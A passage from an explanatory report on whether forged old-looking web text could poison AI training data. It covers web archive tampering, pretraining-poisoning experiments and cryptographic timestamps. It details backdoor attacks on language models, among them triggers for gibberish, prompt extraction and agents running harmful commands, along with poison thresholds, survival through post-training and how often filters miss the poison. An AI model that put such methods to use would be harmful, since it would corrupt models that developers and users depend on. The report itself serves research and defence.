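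The forgers in these cases may also have been more careless than most. Mellor called most of Wright's forgeries "clumsy", and whoever made the Himmler papers used a laser printer for letters supposedly from 1945. Forgers who avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in a history of forgery, so the known cases probably make forged documents look easier to catch than they are.

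## Can a web archive be made to show a false past?

A web archive is the web's closest equivalent to the National Archives. It keeps dated copies of pages that people can consult after the originals change or disappear. The largest, the Internet Archive, held over 900 billion pages in its Wayback Machine in January 2025, according to *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025). Patent lawyers use it to establish when someone first publicly described an invention, and Wikipedia links to it when a source goes offline. If a forger could change these copies, or add old-looking ones, capture dates would be much weaker evidence of a text's age.

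### How an archive stores and shows a page

An archive's crawler requests a page much as a browser does, and the website's server sends back the page's code. The code usually refers to other files, such as images and scripts (small programs that run in the reader's browser), so the crawler fetches those too. The archive stores the files with their capture dates, and the stored copy of the page is called a snapshot. The archive also rewrites the links in the code to point to its own copies of the files instead of the live web. When someone opens the snapshot, their browser reassembles the page from these files, which is called replay.

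Replay can go wrong without any attack. If the archive captured an image months after the page, the reader sees a combination that may never have existed. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2015 study of such mismatches, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*. If the archive fails to rewrite a link, the browser may load today's version of a file into an old page. *Client-side Reconstruction of Composite Mementos Using ServiceWorker* (Alam, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that prevents this by intercepting the browser's requests.

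Someone who wants to falsify a snapshot can interfere at three points. A website can send the crawler a different page from the one people see. Someone who controls the archive's storage can edit the stored copy. Or the reader's browser can load another file during replay and display something different, even though the stored copy hasn't changed.

David Rosenthal, a digital preservation specialist, considers attacks on the display less serious than attacks on the archive itself. In *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017), a post on DSHR's Blog, he points out that an archive can repair faulty replay but can't recover content it has lost.

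### New text on an old Reuters page

*Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) was the first demonstration of such an attack on a reader's view. A 2011 snapshot of reuters.com depended on a file from another website, whose domain name no longer had an owner. The researchers bought the name and put their own file there. Anyone who then opened the snapshot saw the researchers' words and pictures on a page with a 2011 capture date. The researchers did this without breaking into the Wayback Machine or changing its stored copy. They switched the attack off once they knew it worked.

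Another of their attacks used gaps in the archive. If an old page needs a file that the crawler never captured, whoever owns that file's address today can publish a new file there and ask the archive to save it. The archive fills the gap with the copy closest in date, which may be the new one. It records the new file's true capture date, but the reader sees the file's content inside a much older page.

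Neither attack requires preparation before the original capture. *Measuring and Improving Security and Privacy on the Web* (Lerner, 2017) describes two others that require the attacker to plant something in the page before the archive copies it. The researchers found that a large fraction of archived pages were vulnerable to at least one of the attacks, but in most cases only the owner of a particular domain could carry it out.

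The Internet Archive responded quickly by instructing browsers not to load files from outside the archive, which blocked many attacks like the Reuters one. It also began listing the capture date of every file on a page. The list does not stop anyone from filling a gap, but a careful reader could use it to notice a file from 2017 in a page from 2011.

### Testing eight archives

Lerner and colleagues mostly attacked other people's pages, while Kirchner and colleagues asked what publishers could do to archived copies of their own. A publisher might want to "unsay" something embarrassing, and news sites already edit articles without telling readers. Kirchner's team describes an evasive adversary, who gives the archive a false page or none at the time of capture, and an anachronistic adversary, who later changes what an existing snapshot displays.

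Researchers set up ten websites and asked each of eight archives to save at least 195 pages. Every page had a new address that nobody could guess, so the first visitor had to be the archive's crawler. Over several weeks, they recorded the crawlers' network addresses and how each one set up its encrypted connection.

The archives' crawlers were easy to recognise. The Wayback Machine used 19 network addresses, all on the Internet Archive's own network, and the researchers had seen every one after saving 21 pages. Archive.today, a popular service with an anonymous operator, was the hardest to identify. It used 47 addresses on 27 networks, and new ones kept appearing, but its crawlers still had recognisable connection settings. A website that recognises a crawler can send it a special page, and the archive will store that page accurately, with nothing in the copy to show that other visitors saw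 something different.

Another kind of evasion works even if the website can't recognise the crawler. Websites can tell browsers which scripts to block. All eight archives discard this instruction when they host a copy of a page, so a script that is blocked on the live site can run in the archive and change the text.

Changing what a snapshot shows after capture depends on whether the archived page can still run scripts. Many archives keep scripts so that old pages continue to work. For example, a reader can still scroll around the Wayback Machine's copy of an online map. The scripts run each time someone opens the snapshot. If one of them fetches a file that the publisher controls, the publisher can change what readers see by changing that file, while the snapshot's code and capture date stay the same.

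Seven of the eight archives were vulnerable to this. The table separates attacks that loaded a file archived later from those that loaded one from the live web.

| Archive | Later file in the archive | File on the live web |
|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Yes | Yes |
| Arquivo (Portugal) | Yes | Yes |
| Conifer | Yes | Yes |
| Ghost Archive | Yes | Yes |
| Megalodon (Japan) | Yes, in one viewing mode | Yes, in one viewing mode |
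| Perma.cc | No | Yes |
| FreezePage | No | Yes |
| Archive.today | No | No |

Archive.today resisted tampering because it runs a page's scripts only once, during capture, and then saves the finished page without anything that could run again. Its copy of the same online map is therefore static.

The researchers got past the Wayback Machine's 2017 defence because it did not cover every page on the archive's own site. Kirchner and colleagues recommend applying the same restrictions to every page. They also recommend giving snapshots unpredictable addresses, so that a page can't refer to a file the archive hasn't saved yet.

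The researchers contacted the archives in April 2025. Perma.cc, which Harvard's Library Innovation Lab runs, released patches against live-web loading by the end of the month but said that evasion was "hard to avoid". Megalodon had already tightened its security in January and February, while the study was under way, but left one viewing mode open. It never replied. The Internet Archive was still considering the findings in mid-May, and the paper, published that October, reports no fix from it.

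The researchers showed what publishers could do, but did not look for any who had done it. They tested only pages they had built themselves. A publisher must put the script in a page before the archive captures it. The researchers warn that the traces would be hard to find, even for an expert reading the page's code.

### The operator of Archive.today

Archive.today, the one archive that publishers could not alter after capture, was later caught changing its own snapshots. The dispute began with a 2023 post by the blogger Jani Patokallio about who might run the site. From about 11 January 2026, an Archive.today page that checks whether visitors are human made their browsers send repeated requests to Patokallio's blog, Gyrovague, in a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overload the blog. Patokallio's own account, *archive.yesterday*, also describes threatening emails from the operator.

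The English Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to Archive.today. Mitchsavl reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that its editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February about whether to keep them. On 18 February, evidence emerged that Archive.today's operator had edited some snapshots. Two days later the discussion ended with a decision to remove the links and prevent new ones.

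One of the altered snapshots was a copy of a 2012 blog post with a capture date of 30 May 2021. Its comment box was labelled "Comment as: Nora", a name the operator had apparently been using as an alias. In February 2026 the label showed Patokallio's name instead, which put text from 2026 under a 2021 capture date. The label later changed back. *The Disintegration Loops* (Nelson, 2026) calls this the first known case of a major web archive deliberately and maliciously changing its contents.

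Researchers had worried for years that a web archive could be made to show a false past. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) gives the example of a fictional private archive that lowers the carbon dioxide level on its copy of a NASA page from 406.31 to 270.31 parts per million. Anyone who had recorded a hash of the page before the change could prove that it was altered.

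Wikipedia's editors had no such hash. They could show what had happened because somebody had saved the altered page to Megalodon before the operator reversed the edit. But one archive is a poor tool for copying another. Nelson once passed a tweet through a chain of archives and found that it lost information at every step. Megalodon's copy of the altered snapshot displayed so badly in his browser that he had to look for the name in the code. A snapshot can also change in appearance without tampering, because archives update their replay software. A page that Nelson saved to Perma.cc in 2019 looks different today, probably for that reason.

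Outsiders also can't tell whether the operator edited the stored copy or only the page the site sent to readers. Nelson suspects that Archive.today may keep only its own converted version of each page, not the original files.

Some editors disagreed with Wikipedia's decision because they worried about losing sources that no other archive had saved. Others valued the site because it gets around paywalls, according to Heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. In the comments below Mitchsavl's article, an editor called VampaVampa objected that the evidence came from a single case in unusual circumstances, and that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the report of tampering, although the dates in the article imply a longer gap.

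The objection is fair about the numbers. Patokallio writes of "a series" of altered articles, while the site had saved around 500 million pages by 2021. A few edits made out of spite are very weak evidence that many other snapshots are false. But they show that the operator was able and willing to alter snapshots, and a reader cannot tell which other pages are affected. That is a good reason for someone who needs a trustworthy date to look for another source. In June, after further disputes with the operator, the ban was extended to all Wikimedia projects.

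### Has anyone tampered with the Wayback Machine?

The best-known accusation came from the television host Joy-Ann Reid, who said that hackers had added anti-gay posts to the Wayback Machine's copies of her old blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering and noted that different organisations had saved at least some of the disputed posts on different dates. According to comments on Rosenthal's post, the Library of Congress and Archive.today both had copies. The Library used the same capture technology as the Wayback Machine but different storage technology, and Archive.today used different technology for both. Rosenthal argued that the hacking claim was improbable because an attacker would have had to compromise those two archives as well, though Archive.today's copies would be less convincing evidence now.

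In October 2024, intruders broke into the Internet Archive's systems, stole data on 31 million users and defaced the website, as KQED's *Hackers Steal Information From 31 Million Internet Archive Users* reports. The founder, Brewster Kahle, said they had displayed their message through a vulnerable script library, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). This changed what visitors saw without requiring edits to any snapshots. In an update a week later, the Internet Archive (2024) said its stored data was safe.

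This is reassuring, but it is the organisation's own assessment. The breach is weak evidence that anyone could rewrite snapshots, because the archive may store them on different systems from its user accounts and website scripts. It does show that the largest web archive is a target and that intruders have broken in at least once.

### What would a training pipeline read?

None of these studies fed altered snapshots to the software that prepares training data, so we can only infer how such snapshots would affect a pretraining corpus. The main question is whether that software runs scripts.

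A pipeline that reads only a page's stored code would not pick up most changes made after capture, because the new text is in a separate file that a browser has to fetch and insert. Rosenthal thought it extremely likely that the Wayback Machine delivers the code its crawler originally received. He advised on DSHR's Blog that legal evidence and other critical uses should rely on this code instead of the displayed page. The same advice would suit developers. Common Crawl's captures should be even safer from this kind of change, since developers can work directly from the stored files without a replay site.

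Some pipelines might open snapshots in an automated browser, because many modern pages contain little text until their scripts run. Such a pipeline would collect the same text a human reader sees. If the Reuters attack were still active, the pipeline could therefore date new text to 2011.

Ignoring scripts also has a drawback, because a page's code can contain one text and a script that replaces it with another for ordinary visitors. Kirchner and colleagues used this trick against FreezePage, which disables some scripts. A pipeline that never runs scripts would presumably also read the original text, which no visitor to the live site ever saw.

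Evasion is probably the bigger danger for training data, because it affects the stored copy. The owner of the gardening-club website could send a crawler the dangerous advice about green beans and show human visitors a correct recipe. The poisoned version would go into the archive, and no visitor would complain. Common Crawl was not among the eight archives tested, but there is little reason to think its crawler would be much harder to recognise. The capture date would still be April 2026, though, so the poisoned page would not look old.

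Saving a page to an archive can also attract other crawlers. Perma.cc publishes the addresses of newly archived pages, and within a week the pages the researchers saved there had received roughly ten times as many unrelated visits as those saved elsewhere. Many came from a crawler that the Chinese company ByteDance uses to gather training data. These crawlers visited the live pages, so they would have recorded the real dates.

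Publishers believe that AI companies take text from archives. The New York Times and the Guardian have blocked the Internet Archive for this reason, and Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that hundreds of local papers have done the same. Their belief doesn't prove that developers use archived copies, but the blocking will leave fewer independent snapshots of genuine articles, which will make their age harder to prove.

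### Faking an earlier capture date

These attacks change what a snapshot displays under a date the archive has already recorded, but they do not create an earlier capture date. To show the gardening-club article in a snapshot from 2011, a forger would need a page that an archive captured in 2011 and that still loads a file he can take over. The article would then appear at that page's address, while its own address would still have no capture before April 2026. The publisher's attack would not help a forger starting now, because he would have had to plant the script before the old capture.

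An archive's operator could presumably put any date on a snapshot. Nobody seems to have caught Archive.today doing this, and the known edits to its snapshots did not change the capture dates. At Common Crawl or the Internet Archive, a false date would probably require a dishonest employee or an intruder who could write to the archive's storage.

Dates copied from one archive to another are a possible weak point. When Nelson saved the Wayback Machine's copy of a tweet to Archive.today, the new snapshot carried both the Wayback Machine's date, 1 May 2018, and Archive.today's own, 7 April 2019. Archive.today took the earlier date from the Wayback Machine, so anyone who relies on it has to trust both archives. Nelson did not test whether such a date could be forged.

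A forger might find it easier to remove evidence than to create it. During the dispute over Reid's blog, somebody added an exclusion request to the live site, and the Wayback Machine's copies disappeared from public view. The Internet Archive said the process was fully automated. If the gardening club's address had a 2015 snapshot with different content, the site's owner might be able to hide it the same way, and an investigator would lose one of the few signs that the article was new.

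## How much poisoned text does it take to change a model?

Even if the gardening-club article gets into a pretraining corpus, it will be one page among hundreds of millions, and the model may learn nothing from it. Researchers have tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need by training models on corpora they poisoned themselves. None of the main experiments used a false date, so they measure only how poisoned text in general affects a model trained on it.

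### Swapping data after publication

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get harmful examples into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They began with image datasets, which often contain only captions and web addresses. Users have to download the images from the original websites, some of which may have new owners by then.

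The researchers looked for addresses on expired domains, which anyone can buy and which may also make new text look old. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either the LAION-400M or the COYO-700M dataset. They then bought a few domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total. Models trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time.

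Their second attack was on Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Developers usually download a complete copy that Wikipedia publishes on a fixed schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before the copying stays in that copy. From past edits and schedules, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across other languages. They did not factor in account bans or limits on rapid editing, and they made no edits to test the estimates.

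Six of the image datasets have since started publishing a hash of each image, a short number computed from the file that changes if the file changes. Anyone downloading an image can discard it if the hash doesn't match, but this also throws away a lot of harmless data. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online after five years, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before finalising the copy. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

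Neither defence would protect Common Crawl much, because nobody has a trusted version of the whole web to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already bought domains to poison two of the image datasets, and found no sign of it. The one domain that looked suspicious was serving advertisements.

### Poison as a share of the corpus

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens to measure the effect. They then turned the raw models into chatbots through post-training. This began with fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

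The researchers tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with a dangerous request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change the model's beliefs for every user, for example by making it prefer one brand of printer or think California is larger than Texas.

All but one of these attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. The exception was the backdoor for dangerous requests. The models had not learned to give coherent answers to such requests even before safety training, so post-training did not cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour needs more poisoned examples than the others.

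The gibberish attack still worked when it was repeated with less poison, at 0.001% of tokens. Even a small share of a very large corpus is a lot of text. If an attacker needed 0.1%, a trillion-token corpus would require a billion poisoned tokens.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, suspected that the share of poisoned text was the wrong measure. Zhang's team had trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they could not tell whether a larger corpus needs more poison. Souly's team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They increased the corpus with the size of the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

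Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. To test whether the phrase made a model write gibberish, the researchers measured how much it raised the perplexity of the output. A rise of 50 already means noticeably broken text. The rise was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The table compares this with the amounts an attacker would need if poisoning required a fixed share of the corpus. Its rows cover the corpus Zhang's team used, the largest corpus in Souly's study, and the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.

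| Corpus, tokens | 0.1% | 0.001% | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 100 million | 1 million | 420,000 |
| 260 billion | 260 million | 2.6 million | 420,000 |
| 15 trillion | 15 billion | 150 million | 420,000 |

The two studies found that the gibberish attack takes similar amounts of poisoned text. Zhang's team needed about a million tokens at the lowest share that clearly worked, which is within a factor of three of Souly's figure. The estimates diverge only when the results are extrapolated to a larger corpus, and for 15 trillion tokens they differ by a factor of more than 350.

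Souly and colleagues also found in two other settings that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one, they continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same result for fine-tuning with a backdoor that makes a model misuse its software tools, but with a higher threshold. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

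It is unclear why extra clean text dilutes the poison so little. Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra text. Souly's team also suspect that the attack requires poison in a certain number of separate training steps. When they packed more poisoned examples into each step, it took more examples in total to poison the model.

### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

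The 250-document result is about getting a model to produce random tokens, an unusually easy behaviour because it requires no understanding. The researchers could also measure success without any post-training. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

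Anthropic also argues that getting a particular text into the training data is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. But a longer page may not fully substitute for more pages, because Souly's results suggest that concentrated poison works less well than the same amount spread out.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of harmful behaviour. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining corpus and used clean data for all later training.

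With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that might appear in a user's own request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was an unusual string of characters. A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 tries. This measure is generous, since an agent that misbehaved on only 8% of independent tries would score about 93%, but it is reasonable for an agent that many people use many times.

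Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison, using the weaker trigger and one training run for each amount. The attack succeeded 20.0% of the time with 0.1% of tokens poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. By the same arithmetic, the 0.1% runs contained about half a million poisoned documents, or 2,000 times Souly's 250. The experiment suggests that a reliable harmful backdoor needs much more poison than a gibberish one. But because the corpus was always 100 billion tokens, it does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for this behaviour.

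### Getting a comment into a corpus

All of these training experiments put the poison directly into the corpus. An outside attacker has to post it on the web, where crawlers may miss it or filters may remove it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach the corpus.

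They chose comments because earlier work had relied too heavily on Wikipedia. Zhang's team had argued that an attacker could poison nearly 0.3% of a corpus through Wikipedia alone, but Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their data. It accounts for only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a more recent corpus. If an attacker could still alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3 would be poisoned.

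Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting anything on real websites, they replaced existing comments in the stored copies with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words per pair. They then ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3. The main-text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product of the three:

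P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, 0.15%. The filtering rate is the product of three rates. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both. Most of this loss seems to have little to do with the poison, because the filters score a whole page and a short comment barely changes the score. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time.

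At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to plant 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that total.

The estimate may also be too high because a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a larger sample, at most 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall chance to about 0.03%, and spam protection could reduce it further. However, an attacker could skip pages without comments instead of choosing at random.

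It is also doubtful that 250 comments would be enough. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while these comments averaged 37.5 words. Souly's documents also contained gibberish, which further processing often removes.

The method can also rule out a possible route for poisoned text. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

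### Poison that survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. They used 257 to 310 pages for each attack.

| Poison in the page | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
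| Trigger phrase in a harmful exchange | 6.7% |
| Trigger phrase followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger phrase followed by repeated instructions | 1.0% |

The content of the harmful answers survived in 70.0% of cases, but without the trigger phrase the answers no longer teach a backdoor. Rewriting seems to work well against strange strings but badly against ordinary claims, such as the advice about green beans. It would also remove much of a fake-vintage article's period style, along with any stylistic clue that the article was fake.

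### Does later training remove the poison?

To see whether comments could change a model, Graf and colleagues trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested each model on held-out questions and counted how often it gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted. They repeated the test after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies.

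The table shows the percentage-point increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size when 0.1% of tokens were poisoned. The poison was laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant in the first two columns, and as plain text with no labels in the last.

| Parameters | Conversation, before tuning | Conversation, after tuning | Plain text, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
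| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

Before tuning, the effect was about the same at every size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept under 15%. In the largest models, the plain-text poison had almost no remaining effect. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but the overall decline is clear.

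Hu's results suggest the opposite. After all the clean training, the backdoor with the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest agent, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Preference training hardly changed these rates, and neither did a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises tasks and learns from its successes. The effect of the poison's form was also the opposite. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2% in the largest agent.

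The amount of poison doesn't explain this disagreement. Graf's larger models were trained on more poisoned text than the smaller ones, because their corpora were larger and the share was fixed, while Hu's models were all trained on the same amount. The disagreement may come from what the models learn from the poison. A backdoor depends on a trigger that clean training examples rarely contain, so later training has few chances to correct it, but it may more easily remove a mild preference between two companies. Nobody has tested this directly, and neither study used models larger than 4 billion parameters. Zhang's team, whose largest model had 7 billion, saw no clear effect of size for most of their attacks.

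Clean training does sometimes remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made the model answer harmful requests. Clean preference training deactivated it, and that training directly conflicted with the backdoor because it taught the model to be harmless. In Souly's experiment with the switch to German, more clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had spread out the poison.

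Developers and attackers therefore can't be sure whether poisoning will survive post-training. It is especially hard for attackers to predict when they don't know what the later training will contain.

### False beliefs without a trigger

A forged article with dangerous advice doesn't need a trigger, because its author wants the model to misinform everyone who reads its answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied how such false beliefs spread from a model's answers to its decisions. They further trained existing models instead of pretraining new ones, using data with a much higher share of poisoned text than a web corpus would contain.

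In one experiment, researchers trained eight models on 1,000 statements for each false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. They also answered yes-or-no questions in a game, where a fixed rule used their answers to choose the capital from eight cities. In the game, however, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

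The reverse happened when Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair one of the models by training it on true statements. The model again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing. A clean model with the same extra training scored 88.4%. In the repaired model's earlier training, false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers instead added the false statements alongside the true ones, accuracy after the repair was 82.7%. This second case is closer to web poisoning, since a forger can add false pages but cannot remove the correct ones.

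Their other experiment used real Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges of deliberately lighting fires. After the models were trained on 100 passages from the posts, 15 of their 36 answers included claims of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

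Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183. Others claimed 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. In a follow-up, passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" still led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers. Similarly, answers from a model trained on the gardening-club article might omit the hour of boiling but still include the claim that boiling water is enough.

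### Finding the poison

Several recent studies tested filters on poisoned data, with very different results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tried removing text with unusually high perplexity. At a false-alarm rate under 5%, this caught 2.8% of poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned examples were more predictable (lower in perplexity) than the clean ones. Removing the most predictable text would have worked much better on two of the datasets, but a developer would have to know in advance to do this.

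*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. Most versions of the three anomaly detectors and the language-model judge it tested found none of the poison, which read like ordinary material on the subject. The best result comes from *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets that pair images with text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean data. A developer could probably accept that loss, but the filter may not work nearly as well on text alone.

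Poisoned text can teach a model a behaviour that the text doesn't contain. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens and got models to give a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training data. They propose this as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone has trained on their data. An attacker could use the same technique, and a developer who searched the corpus for the response would not find it.

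Graf and colleagues suggest checking where text came from as well as what it contains. Developers could treat comments separately from the main text, trust pages less if anyone can post on them, and compare copies of a page from different crawls. Comparing copies would not help with the gardening-club article, which has no earlier copy.

Testing the finished model is not a reliable substitute. Hu's poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on standard tests of ability, with the largest models at 58.5% and 58.3%. A developer can also block harmful actions as an agent attempts them. The screening system in *SilentCall* caught every attack in a test of about 10,000 cases, with false alarms in 1.73%. But it relies on an agent having to issue a command before it can do harm, so it would not stop a chatbot from repeating bad advice about green beans.

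## What can timestamps and provenance standards prove about a text's age?

Since filters miss a lot of poisoned text that reads fluently, Graf and colleagues suggest that developers also check where a text came from. Cryptographic timestamps could help by proving that a file existed by a certain date, and provenance standards could help by setting out how to record where data came from, who handled it and when. Both work best if someone uses them while the text is new, and very few people did that for ordinary web pages before 2022.

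### What a hash can show

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, one of the most common, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always has the same hash, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same SHA-256 hash (a collision) or build a file to fit a hash that already exists. A document therefore has to exist before its hash does. If a newspaper printed a hash in 2011 and a file matches it, that file existed in 2011.

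Some older hash functions are weaker. In 2017, researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. This is of limited help to a forger, because the known attacks create both files together, so neither is newer than the hash. A forger starting in 2026 would need a new file that matches a hash somebody else published years ago. This is much harder, and no published attack does it in practice, even for MD5, for which collisions have been public since 2004.

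The hash has to match exactly, but developers' software strips menus and notices from pages when preparing training data, so the cleaned text no longer has the original page's hash. A developer would have to check the original file before cleaning it and keep a record linking it to the cleaned text.

### Linked timestamps

A hash contains no date, so somebody has to record when the hash first appeared. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with a service that works like a safe-deposit box. The client sends in a document, and the service stores a copy with the date. This approach exposes private documents, takes a lot of storage and fails if the service loses its copy.

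Sending only the hash solves most of this. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate. A digital signature is a number computed with a secret key that anyone can check with the matching public key. The client can later prove where the certificate came from, and the service doesn't have to store anything.

The service could still lie, for example by taking a bribe to sign last year's date. Haber and Stornetta prevent this by linking each certificate to the one before it. The nth certificate is

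Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Here t is the time, ID the client's number and y the hash of the client's document. L is the linking information, which contains the previous client's details and a hash, H, of the previous linking information. Each certificate therefore depends on all the earlier ones. The service also tells each client who made the next request.

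Suppose Alice gets certificate 500 on Monday and Bob gets certificate 501 a minute later. On Friday, a forger pays the service to stamp a new document with Monday's date. The new certificate would have to go between Alice's and Bob's, but Bob's signed certificate already contains Alice's details. Anyone who doubts the forger can ask the neighbouring clients for their certificates. The service's only option is to invent a chain of false certificates and hope that the challenger gives up before reaching the end.

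Their other scheme needs no central service. A program uses the document's hash to pick k witnesses from a public directory, and each witness signs the hash and the date. A forger can't choose the witnesses, because the hash determines who they are. If a fraction ε of the people in the directory would sign a false date for him, he would have to try about (1/ε)ᵏ versions of the document before the program picked only those people. If half the directory would do so and the program picks 80 witnesses, that is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴ versions.

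### Hash trees

Following a chain one certificate at a time can take very long. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, the root. For four documents, A to D, the calculation is

root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

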